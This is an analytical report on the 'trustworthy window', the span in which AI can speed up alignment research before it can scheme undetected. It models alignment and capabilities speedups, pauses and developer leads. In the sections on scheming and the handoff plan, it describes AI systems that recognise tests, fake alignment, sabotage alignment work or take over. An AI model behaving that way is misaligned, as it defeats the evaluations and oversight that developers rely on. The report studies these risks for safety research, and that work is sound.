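# How long AI stays useful and trustworthy when it also speeds up capabilities research

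## The window between useful AI and AI able to scheme

The trustworthy window is the range of capability in which AI systems can greatly speed up AI safety research but cannot yet effectively deceive their developers about what they are trying to do. The term also refers to the calendar time developers spend in that range. Several plans for building very powerful AI safely rely on using systems in this window to work out how to make later, more dangerous systems safe. But the same systems also speed up the research that produces those later systems, which shortens the time developers have to use them with confidence.

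### Alignment research and capabilities research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term for work on an AI's motives, the incentives that lead it to cooperate, and the oversight and monitoring around it. He excludes efforts to protect the wider world from a rogue AI, such as better cyber defences.

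Capabilities research enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost. Progress comes from better algorithms, more data and more computing power.

Capabilities researchers learn whether an idea worked faster than alignment researchers do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes capabilities research as a tight loop in which a researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful AI will do something harmful once it has the chance, but nobody can safely give it that chance to find out. Researchers instead test models for honesty, look for warning signs in their internal workings, or try techniques on weaker and safer models. They then have to judge how far the results carry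 over to the system they care about, with no known correct answers to check that judgement against.

### Scheming, and what good behaviour proves

An AI schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while behaving well enough to avoid correction. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming more briefly as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A system is covert if it hides its actions, aims or abilities from its overseers, and misaligned if its goals differ from what its developers or users intend. A coding agent that openly ignores an instruction is therefore misaligned but not scheming.

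Definitions of scheming vary in breadth. Bowkis and colleagues count any covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, but not isolated lapses such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score through a shortcut. They contrast this with a definition Carlsmith used in 2023, under which a schemer behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Hiding a modest objective from a supervisor takes less foresight than behaving well throughout training for a chance at power, so a system could meet the wider definition well before it met the narrower one.

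Scheming is a special problem because it makes passing a test weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose a developer thinks a new system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and gives it a test that an aligned system would always pass. If a misaligned system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability of alignment from 50% to about 91%. But if a misaligned system could recognise the test and predict what the testers hope to see, so that it would pass 99% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to about 50.3%, and the developer learns almost nothing.

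In 2024 the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research argued in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* that whatever behaviour developers observe, they have to worry that the model is faking it to look aligned. Short of a research breakthrough, Redwood knew of only one way to rule out scheming with confidence, which was to show that a model was incapable of it. Its example of such a model was GPT-4, released in 2023. On this view, developers can trust early systems because they are too weak to scheme, and that reason for trust weakens as systems improve, even if their motives stay the same.

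Some of this erosion is already visible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among the year's main developments that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety testing before release harder. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model had remarked so often that it was in a test that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes among the field's priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Recognising tests is one of the abilities a schemer would need, and it already makes tests less useful, though a model can recognise a test without scheming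 and behave exactly as it would anywhere else. Dedicated tests of scheming ability are needed to assess how close present systems come to having the other abilities.

### The bet

Bowkis and colleagues describe what they call a leading proposal for automating alignment research, which depends on this window. Developers first build AI agents that can do practical alignment work, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests, and confirm that these agents are not scheming. They then use the agents to gather evidence about whether the next generation is safe, and automate more of the research with each generation. Once the agents outperform humans at every relevant alignment task, the developers give them the main responsibility for the research.

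In that last step, the *handoff*, developers let AI systems manage further AI development and its risks with little human checking. Some writers call this deference.

The logic resembles a proof by induction. Agent 0 supplies the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability. Each link has to hold. The gap between one agent and the next must stay small enough for the weaker one's research to cover the stronger, and the first agent must not be scheming, because a scheming Agent 0 could quietly sabotage the work on which everything after it depends. This is where the window comes in. Developers have to check Agent 0 themselves, and they can only do so while its good behaviour still means something. (Bowkis and colleagues go on to argue that the relay can fail even with honest agents, through errors that nobody catches.)

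Carlsmith argues for using AI labour in alignment research because capabilities research will use a great deal of it in any case. If alignment research has to depend on human labour while capabilities research does not, developers will soon have systems they cannot control, unless there is a large and sustained effort to hold capabilities back. Others hold that AI labour will remain unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment. Carlsmith interprets the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, as going further. On his reading, they believe that even human researchers are not up to the problem until technology has enhanced their abilities, and that this would require a long pause in AI development. He thinks the present arguments are too weak to justify giving up on AI labour now, though he also wants as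 much restraint on capabilities as possible.

### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

Carlsmith frames the problem as a competition between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, access to more capable AI drives further progress in capabilities. In the safety loop, *safe* access to more capable AI improves what he calls the security factors: the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, track how risky a given development is, and hold back when necessary. Those improvements allow safe access to stronger systems. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

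The safety loop works only if people can trust the AI systems at every step, but the capabilities loop can continue without that trust. Carlsmith notes that if developers stop building more capable systems, they also forgo the better safety work those systems would have done.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the capabilities loop. In its basic version, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Shortages of human labour, computing power or data can each weaken the loop. The paper's rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration without growth in human labour or computing power, though it appears to be strengthening. Even so, AI assistance could bring the next generation of systems forward by some months without setting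 off a self-sustaining acceleration, and this would shorten the window by the same amount.

Carlsmith also proposes aiming for what he calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". In this zone, AI systems are capable enough to radically improve the security factors, if developers can get that work out of them, but have no real option of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures in place. If developers can manage only a limited slowdown, he suggests this may be the time to use it, because they would have powerful AI help during every month gained.

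Redwood Research described the lower end of a similar zone in a 2024 essay. It defined "transformatively useful AI" as AI capable of substantially reducing the risk from later AIs, for instance by massively accelerating safety research. A system could also qualify by reducing risk in other ways, even if it weren't very good at alignment research.

Carlsmith's sweet spot ends when an AI could disempower humanity, while the trustworthy window ends when it could scheme. Stronger countermeasures can raise the first limit, because an AI's ability to disempower humanity depends on how secure computer systems are and how well people watch for rogue activity. The second limit depends on what developers can learn from the AI's behaviour. An AI might be able to fool its testers, or slip subtle flaws into alignment research, well before it had any hope of taking over. The ability to scheme therefore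 probably comes first, which makes the trustworthy window narrower than the sweet spot. Between the two limits, developers could still get useful work from AI behind strong safeguards, but they could no longer treat good behaviour as a reason to trust it.

Carlsmith lists three main ways in which the sweet spot could fail to help. It may not exist, because any AI capable enough to transform safety work is already capable enough to disempower humanity. It may exist, but AI progress may carry developers through it too fast for it to matter. Or developers may have enough time but still be unable to get the useful work out of the systems. The discussion below applies the second possibility to the trustworthy window. Carlsmith says this danger depends on the size of the sweet spot, the default speed of AI progress, and how far developers can slow down if they try. He also worries that AI may become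 good at capabilities research much earlier than at alignment research, in which case progress would already be fast when the window opened.

### The quantities that matter

The window opens at the *usefulness threshold*, the capability level at which AI can do a large share of alignment research. It closes at the *scheming threshold*, the level at which good behaviour in tests no longer shows that an AI can be trusted. An AI past the scheming threshold is able to scheme but may still have good intentions, and its developers could not confirm this by observing its behaviour.

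Both definitions treat capability as a single scale, which it is not. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay called the same assumption there an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one. The objection is slightly stronger here because the two thresholds require partly different skills. An AI could be excellent at running experiments and poor at long-term deception, or the reverse, and training that improves one skill may not improve the other at the same rate, so the distance between the thresholds depends on what kind of AI developers build.

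The *window width*, or D, is the capability gap between the two thresholds, measured in years of progress at the pace before AI sped up research. A width of two years means that the field would have taken two years to get from one threshold to the other without AI's help, not that developers will have two years.

How long the window lasts depends on the *capabilities speedup*, c, which is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would without AI help. If AI quadruples the pace, a window that would have lasted two years lasts six months. The *alignment speedup*, a, is the same measure for alignment research. Dividing a by c over the same period gives the *speedup ratio*, which shows whether AI speeds up alignment research more or less than capabilities research. A ratio of one means that it speeds up both equally.

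This must be compared with the *required alignment work*, R, which is the number of years researchers would need, without AI help, to do the alignment research that must be finished before AI crosses the scheming threshold. Nobody knows R precisely, and much of the disagreement about whether the bet is sound comes from different estimates of it. A developer can also try to lengthen the window by slowing down, but it can wait only as long as its *lead*, the number of months it is ahead of its closest rival, before that rival overtakes it.

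*Labour speedup* is how much faster the human-type work in research, such as thinking, coding, writing and meetings, gets done. It is usually larger than the speedup of progress. A bakery whose bakers learn to knead and shape dough four times as fast will not sell four times as much bread if its oven holds no more loaves than before. Computing power limits AI research in the same way, because researchers need it both for experiments and for training the final model.

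Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates how staff productivity affects AI progress in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), a response to a productivity figure from the AI developer Anthropic. He estimates that if a company's staff were four times as productive, its research would move about 2.15 times as fast, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power. Overall AI progress would move only about 1.75 times as fast, because roughly a third of it comes from larger training runs, and faster staff wouldn't make those runs larger. He is unsure of the constants and says other plausible values would change the result considerably.

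He also warns that "4x productivity" can mean several things. It can mean that everyone works four times as fast, that AI helps as much as hiring four times as many people would, or that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The first is worth more than the second, and the third is different from both. Kwa (2026), writing in his own name at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also separates labour from progress. He considers it consistent for coding agents to more than double what an Anthropic researcher gets done while the company's overall research and development speeds up by well under two times.

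The same caution applies to alignment research, much of which also consists of experiments that need computing power. A safety team that writes code four times as fast does not necessarily make progress on alignment four times as fast. Comparing a labour speedup for alignment with a progress speedup for capabilities therefore gives a more favourable ratio than developers would actually have.

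## The arithmetic of the two speedups

Whether enough alignment research fits into the window depends on the window's width, the two speedups and the amount of work required. The model below is this report's own, not a published result. Its examples use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple and are not forecasts.

### Constant speedups

In the simplest case, both speedups hold steady from the moment the window opens until it closes. The window is D years wide at the unaided pace. Capabilities advance c times as fast as that, so developers cross the window in D/c calendar years. Alignment researchers meanwhile work a times as fast as they would without AI. By the time the window closes they have done

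alignment work = D × a/c years,

measured, like R, at the unaided pace.

Developers need this to be at least R. (R counts only the work still outstanding when the window opens, since anything researchers finish earlier comes off the bill.) Dividing both sides by D gives the condition

a/c ≥ R/D.

Suppose the window would take one year to cross at the old pace, and AI makes both capabilities and alignment research five times as fast. Developers then cross the window in 2.4 months, and researchers get one year's worth of alignment work done in that time. If the job needs three years of work, they end up two years short. To finish in time, alignment research would have to go 15 times as fast, three times the speedup in capabilities research.

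Making AI better at both kinds of research by the same factor doesn't help, as the one-year window shows:

| Speedup of both kinds of research | Calendar length of the window | Alignment work done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI help) | 12 months | 1 year |
| 2 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 5 | 2.4 months | 1 year |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 1 year |

Researchers get more done each month but have fewer months, and the two effects cancel exactly. Equal acceleration still has a downside, because regulators, boards and courts also have to respond to new AI systems, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that these human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI progress. Only the top row of the table leaves enough time to pass a law that takes a year.

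*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar step to argue against competing to build powerful AI first. If competition doubles the speed of development, AI systems at any given level can serve safety research for only half as long before stronger ones replace them, so less safety research gets done before each new level arrives. In the formula, this is the same as doubling c while holding a fixed, which halves the work. Holding a fixed makes sense when the extra speed comes from money and rivalry. But if AI provides the extra speed, it probably helps alignment researchers too, and the ratio determines how much of the loss they recover.

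The condition is as sensitive to D and R as to the speedups. If the window is six months instead of a year, the ratio needed for three years of work doubles to six. If the window is three years, a ratio of one is enough.

### Holding capabilities still

Now suppose developers stop advancing capabilities for P years somewhere inside the window, while AI goes on helping with alignment research. The pause adds a × P years of work, so the total becomes

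alignment work = D × a/c + a × P years.

The earlier example had a one-year window and both speedups at five. Adding a six-month pause contributes 2.5 years of work, and the rest of the window contributes one year, for a total of 3.5. The three-year job, which needed a ratio of three without the pause, now fits with a ratio of one.

But the job fits only because AI is fast enough. If AI doubled the pace of both kinds of research, the same six-month pause would bring the total to two years, and the job would be unfinished. With a fourfold speedup the total is exactly three years, and with a tenfold speedup it is six.

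So the absolute size of the alignment speedup matters a great deal once developers pause capabilities, even though it made no difference in the table above. While capabilities are advancing, a better AI reduces the number of months available at the same rate as it makes each month more productive. During a pause, the developers decide how many months there are, so any extra speed in alignment research adds to total progress without shortening the time available.

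Developers don't have to stop completely to get this benefit. If they slowed capabilities from five times the old pace to two and a half times, and kept alignment research at five, they would take 4.8 months to cross the window and get two years of alignment work done. Crossing at full speed and pausing for 2.4 months would give the same result, because both add 2.4 months, each worth five months of unaided work. If they used no AI at all for capabilities, they would take the full year to cross and get five years of alignment work done. Whether developers slow down or pause, the extra time comes out of their lead.

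### A capabilities speedup that rises

Constant speedups are unrealistic, because AI should be better at research near the end of the window than near the beginning. Let x be developers' progress through the window, measured in capability, from 0 at the usefulness threshold to 1 at the scheming threshold. If the capabilities speedup is c = 2 × 5^x, it rises from 2 to 10 over the window.

The time needed to cross a thin slice of a one-year window is the slice's width divided by the speedup at that point. Adding up these times gives (1 − 1/5) ÷ (2 × ln 5), which is about 0.25 years, or three months. Developers spend about two months in the first half of the capability range and less than one month in the second half. They cross the last quarter in about 11 days. The economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows a similar pattern. In its scenario, AI covers the upper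 half of its capability range in the last 3 of 18 months.

If alignment research speeds up as much as capabilities research throughout, researchers still finish one year of work. But half of that work arrives in the last four weeks, when people have the least time to read it, check it and act on it.

A delay in the alignment speedup reduces the total alignment work done in the window. Suppose alignment researchers get the same boost as capabilities researchers, but only after AI has advanced by another quarter of the window. Because the speedup grows fivefold across the window, and 5 to the power of −0.25 is 0.67, their speedup is always about 67% of the capabilities speedup. At the opening, it is about 1.3 instead of 2. They complete about 0.67 years of work in the window instead of one. The loss is larger when the speedup climbs more steeply. If the speedup only doubled across the window,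 the same delay would reduce the work by 16% instead of a third.

A rising speedup also changes when a pause is most useful. Suppose again that the job needs three years of work and the ratio stays at one. The window supplies one year, so a pause has to supply the other two.

| Where developers pause | Alignment speedup there | Pause needed | Time left before the scheming threshold at full speed |
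|---|---|---|---|
| At the opening | 2 | 12 months | 3 months |
| Halfway through | 4.5 | 5.4 months | 4 weeks |
| Three quarters through | 6.7 | 3.6 months | 11 days |
| At the very end | 10 | 2.4 months | None |

A late pause takes much less time, and developers with a four-month lead would only have time for the last two rows. But it leaves very little room for error, because nobody can measure the scheming threshold directly. Developers who aimed for the three-quarter mark but noticed it two weeks late would already have passed the threshold.

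### Where a ratio other than one could come from

The ratio can differ from one even if AI supplies the same extra labour to both kinds of research. A common way to account for limited computing power is to raise the labour multiplier to a power below one. Sixteen times the labour then makes progress 4 times as fast with an exponent of 0.5 and 8 times as fast with an exponent of 0.75. Economists use the same form for other inputs. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, an exponent of one half means that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace of research.

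If capabilities research had the lower exponent and alignment research the higher one, the ratio would be two, and a one-year window would yield two years of alignment work. If the exponents were reversed, it would yield six months.

Waiting for people can wipe out this kind of advantage. Suppose an alignment project used to take ten weeks, two of which the team spent waiting for human judgement, such as a decision about whether a result means what it seems to mean. An eightfold speedup cuts the other eight weeks to one but leaves the two weeks of waiting, so the project now takes three weeks, a speedup of only 3.3. If capabilities research speeds up by a factor of 4, the ratio of the alignment speedup to the capabilities speedup falls from 2 to 0.83. However good AI became at the rest of the work, the project could never go more than five times as fast.

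This arithmetic underlies Carlsmith's worry that alignment research could still depend on human labour when capabilities research does not. His follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes an exception for cases where safety needs only a little of that labour, which corresponds to a small R in the model. The human share of one fifth used here is only an illustration.

Developers also partly determine the ratio by how they divide their computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts with a company that puts 50% of its computing power into capabilities research and 5% into safety. With an exponent of one half, halving the capabilities share slows that research to about 71% of its former pace. Moving the freed 25 percentage points to safety would increase the safety share sixfold. If safety research responded to computing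 power in the same way, which is a generous assumption, it would go about 2.4 times as fast, and the ratio of the two speeds would improve by a factor of about 3.5. A company willing to accept slower capabilities progress could therefore change the ratio considerably without improving its AI.

### Research that has to happen in order

So far, the model has treated a year of alignment work as a quantity that can be divided among any number of workers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to that assumption in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He is responding to the argument that research which advances capabilities is good on balance if it advances alignment more. That argument relies on the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress being above one, so his objection also applies to the model here.

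Soares imagines that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Teams can do 900 of these in parallel, in chunks of five years, for example with 180 people working for five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four chunks that each take 25 years, no matter how many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If a project immediately completed all 900 parallel person-years but brought AGI forward by two years, it would have done 90% of the work. By his reckoning, it would also have doomed the effort, because the remaining chunks each take 25 years and only 24 would be left.

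The window model needs a second condition to handle this. Let s be the *serial speedup*, meaning how many times faster AI gets through a chain of steps in which each one depends on the last, and let L be the length in years of the longest such chain. Then developers also need

s × (D/c + P) ≥ L.

In the example, capabilities research moves at five times the old pace, which shrinks the one-year window to 2.4 months. A 25-year chain would have to run 125 times as fast to fit. A six-month pause would lower that to about 36 times as fast. Running more copies of the AI wouldn't change either number.

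How far AI could shorten such a chain depends on why it is long. An AI that thinks faster will finish sooner if the time goes on one person thinking hard, but it helps less if each experiment has to wait for the one before. Soares believes there is a third reason, which is that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and replacing them can take a new generation, raised on the old framework but young enough to look past it. Perhaps a newly trained AI could play the part of that generation, and decades might shrink to months, but this is speculation.

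One commenter on Soares's post objected that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering is easy to split up, as the rapid progress of technology in wartime shows. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve, but that many engineers could work in parallel once somebody figures that out. Soares places theory at the serial end, the study of how existing systems behave at the parallel end, and much current alignment work in between.

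Another commenter asked whether capabilities research also has serial parts. If it does, they limit c just as the serial parts of alignment research limit a, and the window lasts longer than we would estimate from the amount of AI labour alone. The commenter suspected that Soares thinks few such steps remain in capabilities research, so that only alignment would still be slowed by serial work.

On another view, called "alignment escape velocity", developers only need methods good enough for the next system, which then helps them find methods for the one after it. They don't need a complete theory before the window closes. This would break Soares's long chains into short ones, but it would also replace one deadline with several. If a one-year window contains four equal generations of AI and the ratio is one, each generation supplies three months of alignment work. If making the second generation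 safe takes five months of work, the developers fail at that step, even if all the steps together need less than a year.

### Whether late research is worth more

The model also counts a year of alignment work as equally valuable whenever it happens. Many people in the field think that research close to the danger is worth far more. Researchers will have better systems to study by then, and more people will take the problem seriously. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, criticised researchers who knowingly advance capabilities. A commenter on the post argued that later work is worth more, and guessed that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe.

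In the same comment's example, making AI look a year more advanced today might bring AGI only half a year closer, because investment, chip production and training new researchers also take time. The world loses a year now and gets half of it back later, so it breaks even if later years are worth twice as much. The commenter thought faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about 2020, when GPT-3 came out, though less harmful than it looks, and didn't take the calculation as a reason to speed up.

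Others disputed the premise that fast progress now means slower progress later. One reply cited preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies, in which a large advance did not seem to affect the later rate of progress.

In the window model, a higher value for late work acts like a higher alignment speedup. In the example where capabilities speed up from 2 to 10 times and alignment keeps pace, each half of the capability range supplies six months of work. If work in the second half is worth twice as much, the window yields the equivalent of 1.5 years instead of one. The gain is only half a year because the window passes too quickly to contain much late research. A pause near the end would benefit much more from the higher value of late work.

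Toby Ord (2014), writing for the Global Priorities Project, weighed the reasons to do existential risk work early against the reasons to wait. He argued that people have trouble seeing far ahead and may spend years on the wrong problem, or on one that others would have solved anyway. Early research on a specific risk could therefore have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. He saw a stronger case for starting early on work that improves the field itself, such as choosing a direction or recruiting people, and on work with many stages that must be done in sequence. He was least certain of the argument from stages, because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25.

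Gan also finds a case for starting safety research early, at least when a company takes the computing power for it from serving customers rather than from capabilities research. In his model, knowledge reduces risk at every moment after it is gained, so earlier knowledge protects more of the dangerous period. The window model leaves out this benefit because it treats all the required work as due on a single date. It therefore undervalues early research if systems inside the window already carry some risk.

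How much early work helps also depends on how it combines with later AI work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* draws this distinction in reply to the common claim that most safety work will happen at crunch time. If human and AI work simply add up, an extra year of preparation cuts R by one year, for example from three years to two. If preparation makes the AI's own research more productive, it instead raises the alignment speedup, a. In the example with a six-month pause, doubling a from 5 to 10 would raise the total from 3.5 years of work to 7. Well-posed problems, reliable tests and good data for checking answers might all raise a.

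### Spending a small lead

In *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* (2023), Lukas Finnveden worked through a case that consists almost entirely of the pause term. He imagines a cautious coalition of developers some number of months ahead of everyone else. It advances as fast as its competitors until going further would create a significant risk of an AI takeover. Then it stops advancing capabilities and puts all its effort into alignment until the others catch up.

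The coalition can't go slowly early on and still have its full lead later. To keep a lead of, say, three months, it has to move as fast as its rivals will when they reach the same level of technology. If they will be using AI to speed up their capabilities research by then, the coalition has to do so first.

Finnveden estimates how much research each month of the pause would provide by assuming that 100 tokens, the small pieces of text a language model produces, achieve as much in alignment research as one second of a human researcher's time. He supposes that ten streams of text running in parallel produce ten tokens each. At about 50 tokens a second per stream, such an AI researcher works five times as fast as a person, or 15 times as fast overall because it works around the clock instead of eight hours a day. A model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips, as of early 2023,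 could produce about 20 million tokens a second if it ran on the same chips. Finnveden concludes that every month of lead would provide as much work as 15,000 human researchers do in 15 months.

(The inputs seem to give a higher number. Each AI researcher uses 500 tokens a second, so 20 million tokens a second would be enough for about 40,000 of them.) The more serious weakness is that Finnveden says he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. He also lists practical problems. If the work depends on human supervision, the supervisors may be too few or too slow to keep up, much like the fifth of a project that waits for people. If somebody steals the model, the whole lead disappears at once. And a company may not be able to pay for the training without selling access to the model, which tends to leak information about how it was made.

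Applying these numbers to Soares's example shows how having many researchers differs from having fast ones. At 15 times human speed, a five-year chunk takes four months and a 25-year chunk takes 20 months. A coalition with a four-month lead could finish all 900 person-years of parallel work, with far more workers than it needed. But it would get only a fifth of the way through each 25-year serial chunk, and another million copies of the AI would not get it any further.

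In Finnveden's simple version, the coalition goes from full speed to a complete stop. He thinks it should instead gradually become more careful, giving up some of its lead along the way. Either course requires an organisation that can judge the risks correctly and has committed in advance to a decision that requires a large sacrifice. He considers a slowdown that everyone joins much safer than a pause by one coalition.

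Carlsmith is less sure that developers should save their restraint for late in the process, although he sees the appeal of pausing when AI help is most useful. Earlier restraint might make later restraint easier, because governments and companies would have practised coordinating and set up some of the systems they need for it. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards danger while promising to stop at the last moment.

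The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a late pause by another route in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use its abilities, and to slow down as they run out of easy improvements. In one of his scenarios, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the year after that, which roughly halves it. The best pause is then 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%. These rates are assumptions, and the calculation counts only the interests of people alive today, who lose by waiting because some of them will die before the benefits arrive.

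Bostrom's pause begins once AGI exists, and Finnveden's begins when a takeover becomes a real possibility. Both points may lie beyond the scheming threshold. Finnveden recognises a version of this difficulty when he distinguishes what is safe from what developers can be confident enough is safe. In the window model, a month of pause is worth *a* months of alignment work only if the developers can trust the work. Past the scheming threshold, they would need a reason to trust it other than the AI's good behaviour.

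## Growth models that put months on the window

The formulas for constant and rising speedups work for any window width and any pace of research, so developers cannot use them alone to work out how many months they will have. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a working paper from November 2026, the economist Li Gan quantifies a similar stretch of progress, which he calls the takeoff period. It runs from the *Automated Coder*, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to *top-expert-dominating AI*, which beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

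In the model, the danger that people irreversibly lose control of a misaligned AI grows with capability, without a scheming threshold. A stock of safety research reduces that danger.

### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

A developer in the model divides its computing power, K, among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. It grows at the rate

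dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here t is time in months, so dF/dt is the capability gained per month. Capability research gets a share x of the total computing power K, so xK is the amount it uses. The exponent ε, which Gan sets to one half, determines how strongly research responds to computing power. The remaining term, φ(F), is the research productivity of an AI with capability F. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period, because better AI gets more research done with the same chips.

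Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = σ(F) × y(s).

In this equation, s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, not the serial speedup it stood for earlier. The safety yield, σ(F), is the knowledge gained per month when safety research gets its usual 5% of computing power. The multiplier y(s) adjusts this for other shares. It is 1 at the usual share and only 2.74 when safety research gets all the computing power. The gain is small because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, for instance what developers learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so raising the share from 5% to 100%, a factor of 20, gives a multiplier of 0.5 + 0.5 × √20.

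Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard, λ:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. One part is the *state hazard*, h(F), the danger per month of operating a model with capability F. The other part comes from the *step hazard*, k(F), the danger per unit of capability gained. It reflects the risk of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

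If developers take twice as long to cross the same capability range, they spend twice as many months exposed to the state hazard, but the total step hazard stays the same because they take the same steps. Without new safety knowledge, going slowly would therefore increase the total risk. It helps only if researchers use the time to increase S.

The factor e^(−S) reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion, so each additional 0.69 units of knowledge, S, halves them. Knowledge gained early also lowers the hazard from all later models. The hazard added up over the whole period is H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 1.386, for example, gives a 75% chance.

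### Eighteen months at full speed

Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals the forecasting group published in August 2026. In its worked example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 1.5 years and has a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover.

In Gan's version, the developer again puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and customers get the rest. Computing power doubles every six months, growing eightfold over the takeoff period. That alone would make capability research 2.8 times as fast. Better AI speeds it up another tenfold, for a combined 28-fold increase. Capability barely rises for most of the first year and doesn't pass the halfway mark until 15.1 months.

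Safety research gets no such boost in the base case, because σ is constant. A month of work at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard, whether the researchers have an Automated Coder or something close to top-expert-dominating AI. The ratio of safety progress to capability progress therefore falls 28-fold between the first day and the last. It falls tenfold if we count only AI's contribution and not the growth in computing power.

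The paper's formulas also allow a breakdown by capability, which is this report's arithmetic:

| Part of the capability range | Months spent there | Safety knowledge gained | Share of total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 | 0.95 | 9% |
| Second quarter | 4.1 | 0.35 | 16% |
| Third quarter | 1.9 | 0.17 | 27% |
| Last quarter | 1.0 | 0.09 | 48% |

Almost half of the danger falls in a single month, in which researchers gain about a twentieth of their knowledge.

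The length of the trustworthy window depends on where its two thresholds fall on this scale. If it opens at the Automated Coder and closes at the halfway mark, developers have 15 months. If it opens a quarter of the way up instead, because AI isn't useful for alignment research before then, they have four months. A window from the halfway mark to the three-quarter mark would last about two months. Nobody knows which of these is closest, and F is an abstract index, so developers couldn't use a test to measure where a model falls on it.

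The steepness comes from the tenfold rise in research productivity, which Gan labels illustrative. *AI 2027*, a scenario the same forecasting group published in April 2025, estimated that AI would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 5 with a superhuman coder, 25 with a superhuman AI researcher, 250 with a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 with artificial superintelligence. Top-expert-dominating AI probably falls between the two kinds of researcher, which would make its multiplier 5 to 50 times that of a superhuman coder. Gan's factor of ten is towards the lower end of that range.

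The group has since moved to a new forecasting model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports that the model's median estimates for the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months, and its 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The 18-month scenario is therefore at the slow end of the medians, but the same forecasts give a one in ten chance that the period lasts several years or more.

### Keeping the danger under a ceiling

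One proposal from the AI Futures Project would limit the existential risk that each company may run, for example to 1% per month. Gan caps the combined monthly hazard from all companies at 0.0492, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. He also sets a deadline for each level of capability, 12 months after it would have arrived at full speed. The closest rival would need roughly a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

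At full speed, the hazard passes this ceiling after 13.1 months. By the end it reaches 1.20 a month, and a month at that level would bring a 70% chance of catastrophe.

Gan then calculates the minimum time needed to meet the ceiling. Before counting any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. If safety research gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of delay.

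How comfortable that is depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. If research productivity is less than 0.57 times Gan's fitted value, the 5.8 halvings take more than 30 months, and no arrangement of pauses and slowdowns can keep both promises. The real threshold is higher, because 0.57 assumes that the developer spends all its computing power on safety, which would leave none to advance capabilities.

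Gan therefore also constructs a policy that would work, called *learn-then-replay*. The developer stops at the Automated Coder for 12 months and puts all its computing power into safety research. Then it follows the full-speed path exactly, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5% of the total instead of 50% to move at the original pace, which leaves 87.5% for safety research.

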